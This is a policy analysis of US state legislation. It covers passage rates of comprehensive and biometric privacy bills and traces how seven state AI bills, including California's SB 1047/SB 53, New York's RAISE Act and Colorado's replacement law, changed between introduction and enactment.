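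Vermont's legislature passed a bill in 2024 with a right to sue that covered only large holders of data and their use of sensitive information. Business groups bought social media advertisements asking for a veto. Governor Phil Scott vetoed the bill, the first veto of a state consumer privacy bill, and wrote that the right to sue would make Vermont "a national outlier". He also objected to its rules on children's online services and its cost for small businesses. The Senate failed to override the veto, but Vermont enacted a privacy law in 2026. Byte Back, which includes Vermont in its count, still describes enforcement by the attorney general alone as typical, with limited exceptions such as California's for data breaches.

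Massachusetts could become the fifth state to pass a law in 2026. Its House voted 146–0 in June for a bill that lets individuals sue in some cases, according to WBUR's *Mass. House unanimously passes data privacy bill* (2026). The Senate has passed its own version, so despite the unanimous House vote, the two chambers must still agree on a text, which is where Florida's bill failed in 2021. After the November elections, the ACLU of Massachusetts was still urging legislators to finish the bill and include the right to sue, in *Voters rejected Big Tech's agenda. MA lawmakers should too*. If they finish it by December 31, the 2026 rate will rise from 12.9 to 16.1 percent.

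### Why new laws stopped in 2025

In 2025 legislators introduced comprehensive privacy bills in at least 18 states and passed none. If each of the 31 states still without a law had been as likely to pass one as in 2024, at least one very probably would have.

*Retrospective* (Francis and Stauss, 2025) gives four possible explanations. The states most inclined to pass a law may already have done so. Bills in Alabama, Oklahoma and Georgia failed at the last steps, which may have been bad luck. Legislators may have had more urgent business. Or the bills may have been harder to pass, because Maine and Vermont considered stricter models than most states had adopted.

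Foley adds that businesses opposed legislation in Washington, while consumer groups opposed bills in Georgia and Oklahoma as too weak. He also thinks that children's privacy and AI took up legislators' attention, and that many states may have seen little need for a law because companies already followed the strictest existing laws everywhere.

The 2026 sessions partly test these explanations. Oklahoma and Alabama, two of the three near misses, passed laws, which supports the bad-luck explanation. Consumer groups' opposition can't have been decisive, because Oklahoma's legislature acted despite a letter against the bill from EPIC and Consumer Reports. The theory that states no longer needed a law looks weak, since the same 19 laws existed when Oklahoma acted. Interest in AI and children's safety did not fall in 2026, yet four states acted on privacy.

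The idea that the most willing states had already acted fits the record better. If some 2025 bills were only delayed until 2026, the two years should be counted together. Four states acted in 62 chances (31 states without a law, each counted once a year), or 6.5 percent a year. In 2023 and 2024, 14 states acted in 83 chances, or 16.9 percent a year. A lower underlying rate and a few bills that narrowly failed would produce roughly this pattern. Foley's prediction that years with six or more new laws may never return has held so far, though Massachusetts could bring the 2026 total to five.

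### Amendments continued

By December 2025, Francis had counted nine states that amended their comprehensive privacy laws that year: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Kentucky, Montana, Oregon, Texas, Utah and Virginia. That is 47 percent of the 19 states that had such laws. Fazlioglu (2025), in *US State Comprehensive Privacy Laws Report 2025*, had counted eight by the middle of the year, before California was added. In 2024, only three of the 12 states that began the year with a law amended it (California, Colorado and Virginia), although New Hampshire also made a small change to the law it had passed a few months earlier. Jones lists Connecticut, Delaware, Maryland and New Hampshire among the states that made amendments in 2026.

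PYMNTS, citing an IAPP analysis, reported that the lack of new laws in 2025 reflected maturing state rules more than waning interest. That fairly describes the 19 states with laws, but it doesn't explain why the other 31 passed none, since amending a law in Colorado doesn't take up the Georgia legislature's time.

The number of privacy laws enacted in 2025 is zero if only states' first laws count, but substantial if amendments count too. First laws are the right count for estimating how many more states will require companies to comply. A company already operating in all 19 states probably cares more about amendments, which can be large. Delaware's 2026 amendment, for example, extends the law to companies that handle the data of 10,000 consumers, down from 35,000, according to *State Privacy Patchwork Expands Again* (2026), by the law firm Wiley.

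### How far AI bills resemble privacy bills

Congress passed no general law on privacy or AI, and states acted instead, while companies complained of a patchwork of state laws. The closest match to a comprehensive privacy law is an AI law that applies across private industry. Bills of the two kinds passed at similar rates, with 11 percent of the AI bills on IAPP's July 2025 list passing, compared with 8 percent of privacy bills from 2018 through 2024.

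The privacy record also shows that a slow start doesn't mean a type of law won't spread. After California passed its comprehensive privacy law in June 2018, nearly three years passed before another state enacted one, and that state used a different text. No other state copied Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI systems in 2025, and Colorado has since replaced it. This is only weak evidence that broad AI laws won't spread, because the privacy laws that spread weren't based on the first state's law either.

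State privacy laws, like state AI laws, have faced the threat of federal preemption. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a 2022 bill in Congress, would have displaced most state privacy laws, and an IAPP article that year said state legislators might wait to see what happened. Congress didn't pass the bill, and seven states passed privacy laws in 2023. However, the federal government was not threatening to sue those states or withhold their broadband money, as it has over AI.

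The comparison is weakest on counting. Privacy laws are easier to count than AI laws, because a state can pass AI laws every year on different subjects. By Brennen's count, 46 states passed at least one in 2025, so an enactment rate per state for "any AI law" would have almost no states left to measure. Gluck and colleagues found 2025 bills on chatbots, the most advanced models, health care, liability and "sandboxes", which let companies test products under relaxed rules. AI bills also lack a common text like Washington's. Even the cross-industry bills on IAPP's list increasingly contain separate rules for different AI technologies, and the Brown and ACLU team found few bills that closely matched any of the three model bills it tested.

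The method works better on one AI subject at a time. Two states passed laws on companion chatbots in 2025, and 14 did in the first half of 2026, according to Brennen. If all 14 were first laws, 14 of the remaining 48 states, or 29 percent, acted in six months. If one of the 14 had already passed a law in 2025, the rate would be 27 percent. Comprehensive privacy laws never spread that fast in a full year. Chatbot laws are usually much narrower than privacy laws and face opposition from fewer industries, so a forecaster who applied the privacy rates to chatbot bills in January 2026 would have expected far too few laws.

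## Biometric privacy bills

Only three states have a stand-alone law on biometric identifiers such as fingerprints, face geometry and voiceprints. Illinois passed the first in 2008, Texas followed in 2009 and Washington in 2017. Since then legislators elsewhere have introduced dozens of bills that copy the Illinois act, and none has become law. But about half the states restrict what companies can do with biometric data, mostly through comprehensive privacy laws.

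### The Illinois act and its lawsuits

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) requires a private company to get a person's written release before collecting a fingerprint or face scan. The company must first explain its purpose and how long it will keep the data. It must also publish a schedule for destroying the data, which it can't sell.

Other states have adopted rules similar to BIPA's, but not its private right of action, which lets people sue for $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one, or for their actual losses if those are larger. The table draws on the law firm BCLP's *U.S. biometric laws & pending legislation tracker* (2026) and Perkins Coie's *Oklahoma and Alabama Headline a Busy Spring for Privacy Legislation* (2026).

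| Law | What a company must do first | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, 2008 | Give notice and get a written release | Anyone affected, by lawsuit |
| Texas, 2009 | Give notice and get consent, if the purpose is commercial | Attorney general, up to $25,000 per violation |
| Washington, 2017 | Give notice, get consent or offer a way to prevent later commercial use | Attorney general |
| Colorado, 2024 amendment to its privacy law | Adopt a written policy and get written consent | Attorney general |
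| Oklahoma, 2026 comprehensive privacy law | Get consent, as for other sensitive data | Attorney general, up to $7,500 per violation |

For years BIPA posed little risk to companies, but by February 2019 people had filed more than 200 class actions in two years, according to Winston & Strawn's *Several States Considering Laws Regulating the Collection of Biometric Data* (2019). The Illinois Supreme Court had just ruled, in a case against Six Flags, that a plaintiff does not have to show actual harm. There were more than 850 class actions by the end of 2021 and about 2,000 lawsuits by 2023. Facebook paid $650 million to settle one case and shut down its face recognition system.

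Two more rulings in February 2023 increased companies' potential liability again, as WilmerHale's *Biometric Privacy Law Update* (2023) explains. The court gave people five years to sue and held that every scan without consent is a separate violation. If an employee who has not consented scans a finger at the start and end of each shift, 250 days a year, the employer commits 500 violations a year. Damages for that one employee would be $500,000 a year if the employer was merely negligent, or $2.5 million over five years.

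Illinois legislators limited damages in 2024 by passing SB 2979, which counts violations per person instead of per scan and keeps the right to sue. Biometric Update's *US states keep whacking at biometric privacy laws* reported these terms when state senator Bill Cunningham proposed the bill. The employee in the example could now recover $1,000. According to LawSnap's legal digest *State Privacy Law* (2026), a federal appeals court has since applied the limit to cases that were already pending.

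A tracker would count SB 2979 as an enacted biometric privacy bill, although it reduced what companies owe. Many other bills in such counts would also weaken BIPA. Of the seven bills to amend it on BCLP's January 2026 list, six would narrow it, for instance by exempting biometric time clocks or companies that test self-driving cars, and one would extend it to data about brain activity.

### Bills that copied Illinois, year by year

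IAPP's annual count covers only comprehensive privacy bills, so the table below combines lists from law firms, the ACLU and a news service. Most of these lists stop partway through the year.

| Year | Biometric bills | Modelled on BIPA | Became law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | No reliable count | At least 3 | None |
| 2020 | 5 in 5 states | 4 | None |
| 2021 | No reliable count; more than a dozen states | Most | None |
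| 2022 | No reliable count; at least 8 states | Bills in at least 4 states | None |
| 2023 | 17 in 12 states, early in the year | 11 | None |
| 2024 | 21 in 14 states, by March | Not separated | 1, Colorado's amendment |
| 2025 | 23 in 11 states, by June 2 | About 7 | 1, Montana's amendment |
| 2026 | No reliable count | No reliable count | No stand-alone law by late September |

The three copies in 2019 were a New York bill, which legislators were trying to pass for the third year in a row, and two matching bills in Florida. K&L Gates' *The Biometric Bandwagon Rolls On* (2019) also describes an Arizona bill, but that one was based on Washington's law. Winston & Strawn listed copies in Alaska and Michigan as pending, but those bills had died when the 2017–18 legislatures ended. For 2020, McGuireWoods' *U.S. Biometrics Laws* (2021) covers only bills introduced that year, so it omits the New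 York bill, which was still pending in the second year of its session.

The number of BIPA copies counted in 2021 depends on what qualifies as a copy. In June of that year the law firm Foley (2021) listed 27 states with pending bills modelled on BIPA. In December Miller (2021), in *Targeted biometric privacy proposals fail in US state legislatures*, reported that there were biometric-specific bills in more than a dozen states and that none had passed. Foley's list is longer partly because it includes 2019 bills from New Mexico, Rhode Island and Wisconsin, as well as comprehensive privacy bills, among them the ones that became Virginia's and Colorado's privacy laws in 2021. At least two states therefore passed a copy of BIPA that year by Foley's definition, though neither law lets consumers sue, and none did by Miller's.

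Only partial lists of biometric privacy bills are available for 2022. Troutman Pepper's *A Fresh “Face” of Privacy* (2022) lists bills in seven states in the first quarter, and Husch Blackwell's *Proposed State Privacy Laws Update* (2022) adds West Virginia. In July, Troutman Pepper (2022) named four states whose bills closely followed BIPA, including its right to sue. Two bills came fairly close to passing. Maryland's passed the House of Delegates but stalled in the Senate, and Maine's died because the two chambers could not agree, according to JD Supra's *Proposed State Privacy Law Update* (2022).

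The best-documented year is 2023. WilmerHale counted at least 15 bills in 11 states by February 24. CyberScoop's *Illinois’ biometric privacy law provides blueprint as states seek to curb data* reports that the ACLU counted 17 in the same 11 states and Kentucky. Eleven of the 17 followed a model bill that the ACLU had begun circulating late in 2022. Republicans introduced the bills in four states and Democrats in eight. The copying is much clearer than what the Brown and ACLU team found among AI bills, but the shared text did not help the bills pass.

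The 2024 and 2025 figures are counts of bills on lists kept by the law firm Husch Blackwell. At least nine of the 21 bills in its *Biometric Data Privacy Bills* (2024) were carried over from 2023, so the 2023 and 2024 counts overlap. Husch Blackwell marks 23 bills as biometric in its 2025 list, but six of them deal wholly or partly with neural data, which comes from the brain or nervous system. The seven or so copies of BIPA are four proposals, because Missouri legislators filed theirs three times and New York legislators filed theirs in both chambers.

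One of 21 biometric privacy bills passed in 2024 and one of 23 had passed by June 2025, or about 4 to 5 percent each year. The two that passed, in Colorado and Montana, revised existing privacy laws rather than creating stand-alone biometric laws. Data for 2026 are limited. BCLP's January tracker lists 14 proposals in seven states besides Illinois, nearly all carried over from 2025. One chamber of New Jersey's legislature later passed a biometric bill, according to LexBlog (2026), and the state's session runs through 2027.

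### The right to sue as an obstacle

Most of the copies let people sue, and business groups focused their opposition on that provision. Miller reported that opponents told legislators BIPA had turned Illinois into a "Wild West" of class actions that mainly benefited lawyers. Supporters drew the opposite conclusion from the same lawsuits. Chad Marlow of the ACLU told CyberScoop that the Texas and Washington laws were badly under-enforced because attorneys general lacked the time, money or inclination. That is less true of Texas now, as Venable's *Biometric Data in Focus* (2026) describes the state as willing to enforce its law actively.

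A Maryland biometric privacy bill that would have let people sue failed in 2020. Delegate Sara Love withdrew another in 2021 after it got no further than committee hearings, according to Perkins Coie's *Maryland Legislators Once Again Push for a BIPA-Style Biometric Privacy Bill* (2022). Her 2022 version passed the House. In 2023 she proposed a compromise that limited the right to sue to cases in which a company sells, leases or trades biometric data, and left other enforcement to the attorney general. Three trade groups still testified against the bill, and it failed. In 2024 Maryland passed its comprehensive privacy law, which covers biometric data but has no private right of action.

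Colorado's 2024 amendment is better evidence that the right to sue affects whether a bill passes. Like BIPA, it requires a written policy, a retention schedule and written consent, but only the state can enforce it. It passed in a year when none of the bills copied from BIPA did.

The right to sue can't be the whole explanation, though, because bills without it have also failed, including ones proposed in Arizona in 2019 and 2020. Miller also reported that lobbyists fought biometric bills in general because the technology is profitable. And a legislature considering a comprehensive privacy bill may see little need for a separate biometric one.

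### Other laws that protect biometric data

Most of the protection for biometric data outside the three states comes from comprehensive privacy laws. More than 20 of these laws treat biometric data as sensitive, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *It's Just Math* (September 2026), so companies usually need consent to use it.

A 2024 Oklahoma bill with the same name as Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act was still in committee that March. In March 2026 the governor signed a comprehensive privacy law that protects biometric data. Its definition of biometric data includes data generated from photographs, videos and audio recordings when a company uses it to identify someone, though some states exclude such data. The law applies only to companies that handle the data of at least 100,000 consumers, or 25,000 if they earn more than half their revenue from selling data. Companies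 get 30 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can sue.

Amendments have extended this protection without increasing the number of states that have it. Connecticut already treated biometric data as sensitive, and in 2025 it added information derived from biometric data, according to IAPP. Other changes could narrow the protection. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that legislatures across the country are considering a new exemption from the definition of biometric data. Two of the Illinois bills on BCLP's list would exclude information that a company has converted into a mathematical representation, which is how face recognition systems typically store a face.

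Colorado restricted state and local agencies' use of facial recognition in 2022, two years before it tightened its biometric privacy rules for companies. MultiState counts facial recognition bills as AI bills, so a law like the 2022 one can be counted as an AI law but not as a biometric privacy law.

State bill counts miss laws passed by cities and counties. Portland, Oregon, bans private businesses from using face recognition in places open to the public, and New York City requires stores to post signs if they collect customers' biometric data. In 2026 Erie County banned private companies from collecting biometric data after the Wegmans supermarket chain used face recognition, according to Next City's *Retailers are collecting your biometrics. Some local governments are fighting back* (2026). In September, legislators in Monroe County, New York, voted unanimously to make stores notify customers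 (Fanelli, 2026, *New law will require Monroe County stores to declare use of facial*). New York State still has no general biometric privacy law, though legislators have been proposing one since about 2017.

### Three states or twenty-five

The 23 states with comprehensive privacy laws include Texas but not Illinois or Washington. With those two, 25 states have general limits on how companies use biometric data, assuming that all 23 laws cover it. Florida's narrower law would make it 26. The four comprehensive laws enacted in 2026 take effect in 2027 and 2028, according to Venable's *2026 Mid-Year State Privacy Law Update* (2026), so the limits are now in force in 21 of the 25 states.

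| Measure | States | Forecasting question |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone biometric law | 3 | Will a state pass a law devoted to biometric data, perhaps with a right to sue? |
| Stand-alone or comprehensive law | 25 | Will a state limit what companies do with biometric data? |

The first question matters to companies worried about class actions, and the second to companies planning how to handle customers' face scans.

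The bill counts alone are weak evidence of how rarely BIPA copies pass. About 22 were introduced in 2020, 2023 and 2025, the years with a count. If each had the same 8 percent chance of passing as a comprehensive privacy bill, there would still be about a 16 percent chance that none passed. The record by state is stronger evidence. From 2018 through 2026, the 47 states that had no stand-alone biometric privacy law had roughly 400 chances to pass one, counting each state once for every year its legislature met, and none did. When an event has never happened, a statistical rule of thumb puts the likely upper limit on its rate at three divided by the number of chances. Here that is about 0.75 percent per state per year, or at most roughly one new law every three years across the 47 states. The true limit is probably somewhat higher, because the chances are not independent and one state's success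 could encourage others.

None of the 17 biometric privacy bills the ACLU counted in 2023 passed, but five of the 12 states where legislators introduced them (Tennessee, Kentucky, Maryland, Minnesota and Vermont) have since enacted comprehensive privacy laws. That is 42 percent, compared with 39 percent (13 of 33) of the other states that had no such law when 2023 began. A biometric bill was therefore a poor predictor of whether a state would later protect biometric data through a comprehensive law.

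Massachusetts may soon become the 26th state with general limits on biometric data, if its two chambers agree on a comprehensive privacy bill that covers such data. The number of states with stand-alone laws would still be three. A Massachusetts bill similar to BIPA went to a Ways and Means committee in May 2025, and BCLP still listed it as a proposal in January 2026.

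## How bills change before and after passage

A passage rate measures only the share of bills that become law, but a bill's text can change a great deal before passage and sometimes afterwards. Legislators may amend a bill in committee or on the floor, drop it and file a milder one, or move its contents into an unrelated bill. Governors may veto a bill or sign it in exchange for changes. A legislature can also replace a law before it takes effect, as Colorado did with its 2024 law on high-risk AI.

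Seven AI proposals, each from a different state, illustrate these paths. Comparing the first bill, the text the legislature enacted and the law in force today shows how each one changed. The most important terms for a company are which firms the law covers, what it requires, how large the penalties are, whether individuals can sue and when the duties begin.

### Texas: a milder bill replaced the first one

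In December 2024, state representative Giovanni Capriglione filed HB 1709, the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act. Like Colorado's law, it covered high-risk AI systems, meaning those that help decide matters such as who gets a job, a loan or a home. It would have required companies that developed, distributed or used these systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Companies using them would also have had to write impact assessments.

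Capriglione filed a replacement, HB 149, under the same name in March 2025. It omits the duty of care and the impact assessments. It bans developing or deploying AI with the intent to cause particular harms, such as encouraging suicide or discriminating unlawfully. Unequal results alone don't prove intent to discriminate. Several of the bill's other rules bind only government agencies. The attorney general enforces it and must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. Governor Greg Abbott signed it in June 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

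MultiState's *Despite Narrow Focus, AI Bills Stall in State Legislatures* calls HB 149 the "pared-back version" of Texas's comprehensive AI legislation. Legislators in other states had substantially amended many of that year's broad AI bills or made little progress on them. For example, a New York bill on labeling the origin of synthetic content at first applied to generative AI providers in general, but an amendment limited it to one class of system. Bills that started out narrow did not always pass either. Legislators in 26 states had introduced 65 bills on insurers' use of AI, and only one was law when HB 149 reached Governor Abbott.

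A tracker would record HB 1709 as a failure and HB 149 as a success, which gives a 50 percent passage rate for what was effectively one proposal. That rate doesn't reflect that HB 149 left out most of what HB 1709 would have required of businesses.

### Vetoes in California, Virginia and Colorado

California's SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, covered AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost above $100 million. Developers would have had to write a safety plan before training a model, be able to shut it down, and take reasonable care to prevent it from causing mass casualties or comparable damage. From 2026 they would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year. The attorney general could have sought penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 percent for later violations.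 Legislators softened the bill before passing it, dropping a proposed state agency for frontier models and perjury charges for false safety statements.

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. He then asked a group of academics for advice, and their June 2025 report emphasized transparency. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed much of that advice, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

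SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments. It has no shutdown requirement and no general duty to prevent harm, and its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A version from the summer of 2025 would have required outside audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote.

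Virginia's HB 2094, which also covered high-risk AI, would have required developers and deployers to meet a duty of care to consumers from July 2026. It set penalties of up to $10,000 per violation and gave individuals no right to sue. The legislature passed it by narrow margins in February 2025. Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it in March, arguing that it would burden a growing industry and that existing laws already covered discrimination and misuse of data. Democrats were far short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override him. No comparable law passed in the 2026 session, even though a Democratic governor had taken office.

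A third vetoed proposal has returned in a different form. Colorado legislators voted in 2025 to ban software that landlords use to coordinate rents. Governor Polis agreed that landlords shouldn't use such software to inflate prices, but he vetoed the bill because he thought it would also outlaw legitimate products, according to MultiState. CAID's *State Spotlight* (2026) describes a 2026 bill that partly overlaps with the vetoed one but uses a different legal theory, a ban on using surveillance data to set prices and wages. The new bill had passed the House by April.

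Of these three vetoes, only Newsom's is known to have led to a law on the same subject, and that law was weaker than the vetoed bill. One of the other two led to another attempt, and the other led to nothing. Three cases are too few to estimate how often vetoed AI proposals return.

### New York: changes agreed at signature

New York governors often sign a bill on the condition that legislators amend it early in the next session, a change known as a chapter amendment. Governor Hochul used one for the RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025.

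The June version applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. They had to write a safety protocol and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and they could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

By the time Hochul signed the bill in December, she and legislative leaders had agreed to change most of these terms. The amended law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as California's does, and no longer bans the release of risky models. It cuts the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and takes effect on January 1, 2027. It keeps the 72-hour deadline but omits the bill's audit requirement, which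 Frazier and Thierer had criticized.

Legislators passed the agreed amendment in early 2026. Until then, neither the governor nor legislative leaders intended to enforce the statute as written. A forecaster who read the text in December 2025 would have overstated the maximum penalty for a first violation by a factor of ten.

New York has also weakened an AI law after enacting it. A 2025 amendment removed state agencies' duty to carry out impact assessments and required them to publish a list of the AI systems they use. According to MultiState's review, it was the only 2025 law on AI in employment that any state had enacted by then.

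### Colorado: a law replaced before it took effect

Colorado's SB 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, required developers and deployers of high-risk AI to use reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It was the first US law to put broad duties on both groups, and its sponsors had narrowed it under pressure from the technology industry before Polis signed it, according to CAID. It was to take effect on February 1, 2026.

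In the 2025 regular session, legislators tried to amend the law with SB 25-318 and failed. They tried again in an August special session with SB 25B-004, a bill on the transparency of automated systems, but removed nearly all of its text and enacted only a new effective date, June 30, 2026. CAID lists SB 25B-004 as a law that requires disclosure and impact assessments, though elsewhere on the same page it attributes the delay to that bill. It probably took the description of its requirements from the bill as introduced.

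In October 2025 Polis convened a working group, which released a draft replacement for the 2024 law in March 2026. Its members came from consumer groups, hospitals, school districts, small businesses, large technology companies and venture capital, and all of them supported the draft. On April 27 a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement of the 2024 law (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Four days later Senator Robert Rodriguez, who had sponsored that law, introduced its replacement, SB 26-189. The legislature passed it with one senator and six representatives opposed on the final votes, and Polis signed it on May 14, less than seven weeks before the old law's effective date. The 2024 law will therefore never take effect, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) notes.

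Colorado's replacement for its 2024 AI law drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The replacement covers automated decision-making technology that "materially influences" a decision about a person's education, job, housing, lending, insurance, health care or public benefits. The 2024 law used a broader test, whether AI was a "substantial factor" in the decision, and also covered legal services.

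Colorado's enacted bill requires developers to give deployers documentation on a system's uses, training data and limits, according to the official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026). Deployers must tell people when they use such a system. If a decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain the system's role in plain language, and the person can correct wrong data and ask for a human to review the decision. Developers and deployers must keep records for three years.

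Some changes in the replacement have the opposite effect. Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, highlights a clause that voids contract terms requiring one company to cover a second company's liability for that second company's own discriminatory use of the technology. A software buyer can therefore no longer pass that liability to the vendor by contract. The act creates no new right to sue, but it sets out how courts should divide fault between developers and deployers when people sue under existing discrimination law.

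The text also changed after the working group agreed on it. The March draft gave companies 90 days to fix a violation before the attorney general could act. The enacted version gives them 60 days, if a fix is possible, and only until 2030. Legislators adopted six amendments in the two weeks between introduction and signature. The introduced title of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) mentions only the use of the technology in consequential decisions, and the enacted title adds an appropriation.

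Supporters and opponents of the 2024 law describe the result differently. Morrison Foerster calls the new law "lighter-touch" but notes that it still applies broadly to AI used in important decisions. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) emphasizes that the bill repeals significant portions of the original. Both descriptions are accurate, because Colorado still regulates the same kinds of decision, but companies no longer have a general duty to look for discrimination before they use a system.

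### Illinois: a new duty added

Illinois is the exception among the seven because its law requires more than the California and New York laws it resembles. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, 2026, making Illinois the third state to regulate frontier developers and the first to require outside audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026). Apart from the audits, the three laws are very similar in scope and substance, according to *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (DLA Piper, 2026).

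Representative Daniel Didech had already proposed a yearly third-party audit in February 2025, in the *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2025). A year later, Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed two bills on the same day. *SB3261* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026) combined audits of large frontier developers with rules on chatbots and child protection. *SB3312* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026) had the same title as the eventual law and would have set up a public cloud computing service called ILCompute, but its official synopsis doesn't mention audits.

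The law carries a different number, SB 315. Senator Don Harmon filed that bill in January 2025 as a technical change to the section that names a law on predatory loans (Illinois General Assembly, *SB0315*, 2025). Illinois legislators call such placeholders shell bills and keep them for later use. A Senate committee approved the loan bill 11–0 in March 2025, and the bill then sat unused for more than a year. On May 11, 2026, Edly-Allen filed an amendment replacing its entire text with an AI safety act that included audits.

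The Senate adopted that amendment and three more on May 21 and passed the bill 52–5 the same day, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The House passed it unchanged six days later, 110–0. Edly-Allen's own bill with the same title, which SB0315 replaced, went back to the committee that assigns bills on May 22.

The audit stayed in the bill during those ten days in the Senate, but its terms changed. The table compares the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on May 11, with the enrolled text in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

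| Provision | May 11 amendment | Enrolled text |
|---|---|---|
| Audits begin | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
| Auditor's independence | No specific rules | No financial interest on either side, and no pay that depends on the result |
| Access to documents | Unredacted materials, as necessary | All materials reasonably necessary, though the developer can restrict copying and note-taking |
| What the auditor must report | Any noncompliance it identifies | Whether the developer has substantially complied, and material deviations |
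| Copy the state can see | Redacted only where federal law requires | Redacted also for trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety |
| Yearly disclosure statement and fee | None | Required from January 1, 2027 |
| City and county rules on frontier models | Not mentioned | Not allowed |
| Lawsuits by individuals | Not mentioned | No new right to sue |

Some of these changes strengthen the audit, especially the rules on conflicts of interest, but others weaken it by letting auditors disregard small violations and showing the state less of the report. Senators did not change the coverage or the penalties. Both versions apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, put the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and set maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

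The enrolled text also postpones the safety framework to 2028. The duties to report on new models and serious incidents have no separate start date, so they begin when the act takes effect on January 1, 2027. In its first year, the Illinois law will therefore require less of large developers than California's already does, despite its reputation as the strictest of the three.

The audit checks whether a company follows the act and its own published framework, not whether the framework is good enough. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes the audits as confirming compliance with companies' "own standards".

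### Nebraska: a chatbot act inside a farm data bill

Senator Eliot Bostar introduced the Conversational Artificial Intelligence Safety Act in the Nebraska Legislature in January 2026. The bill, *Legislative Bill 1185* (2026), requires chatbot operators to tell minors that they are talking to AI, take reasonable steps to keep sexual content and simulated romance away from them, and refer users who talk about suicide to crisis services.

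The bill had little visible opposition. A representative of Google spoke in favor at the February hearing, as did the Greater Omaha Chamber and a state technology group, and nobody testified against it, according to the Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement* (2026). The committee approved it 8–0 with seven changes. Most of them corrected wording, but three had some substance:

- Chatbots that a business uses only for customer service are exempt.
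- An operator is now anyone who "makes available" a chatbot to the public. The first version covered only those who both developed it and made it available, so the change brings in companies that offer a chatbot someone else built.
- The attorney general "may" enforce the act, where the first version said "shall".

LB 1185 did not reach the governor as a separate bill. Legislators put its text into LB 525, which the committee's chair, Mike Jacobson, had introduced a year earlier at the governor's request. As introduced, the Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 525* (2025) dealt only with the privacy of farm data. Unicameral Update, the legislature's news service, lists the chatbot provisions as an addition to the bill.

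Governor Jim Pillen signed the combined bill on April 14, 2026. Sections 12 to 18 of the Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 525* (2026) contain the chatbot act, with the duties toward minors word for word as Bostar first wrote them. The act still caps penalties at $500,000 per operator, gives individuals no right to sue, and starts on July 1, 2027.

Three days after LB 525 was signed, FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page *Adopt the Conversational Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) recorded LB 1185 as "indefinitely postponed", although the same entry notes that LB 525 had taken over its provisions. A tracker that classified LB 525 from its 2025 text would miss the law, because that text contains nothing about AI.

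### The seven histories compared

The table compares the first bill in each history with the latest version. The Illinois comparison starts with SB 3312, Edly-Allen's bill with the same title.

| Proposal | Firms covered | Duties | Maximum penalty | Lawsuits by individuals | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, HB 1709 to HB 149 | From high-risk AI to AI used for banned purposes | Removed: duty of care, impact assessments | $200,000 per violation in the law | None in the law | January 2026 |
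| California, SB 1047 to SB 53 | From a test of training cost to one of revenue, for the main duties | Removed: shutdown ability, duty of care, audits | From a share of training cost to $1 million | None in the law, except by whistleblowers | From 2025 to January 2026 |
| Virginia, HB 2094 | High-risk AI, before the veto | None survive | $10,000 in the vetoed bill | None in the bill | July 2026 in the vetoed bill |
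| New York, RAISE Act | From a test of computing cost to one of revenue | Removed: ban on releasing risky models. Added: oversight office | From $30 million to $3 million | None | Postponed to January 2027 |
| Colorado, SB 24-205 to SB 26-189 | From "substantial factor" to "materially influences"; legal services dropped | Removed: duty of care, impact assessments. Added: limits on liability contracts | $20,000 per violation | No new right | From February 2026 to June 2026 to January 2027 |
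| Illinois, SB 3312 to SB 315 | Frontier developers | Added: audits, yearly disclosure. Removed: public computing service | $3 million in the law | None | January 2027; frameworks and audits in January 2028 |
| Nebraska, LB 1185 to LB 525 | Customer service chatbots removed; companies offering others' chatbots added | Unchanged for minors | $500,000 per operator, unchanged | None, unchanged | July 2027, unchanged |

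Four of the six proposals that became law (Texas, California, New York and Colorado) lost a duty to prevent harm or to assess it in advance. The remaining provisions mostly require companies to disclose information by publishing their plans, reporting incidents or telling people about automated decisions. Texas also kept its bans on intentional harm.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The objection is that a company can comply fully by publishing a weak plan and following it. Illinois has partly answered this, since an auditor will check that a company follows its plan.

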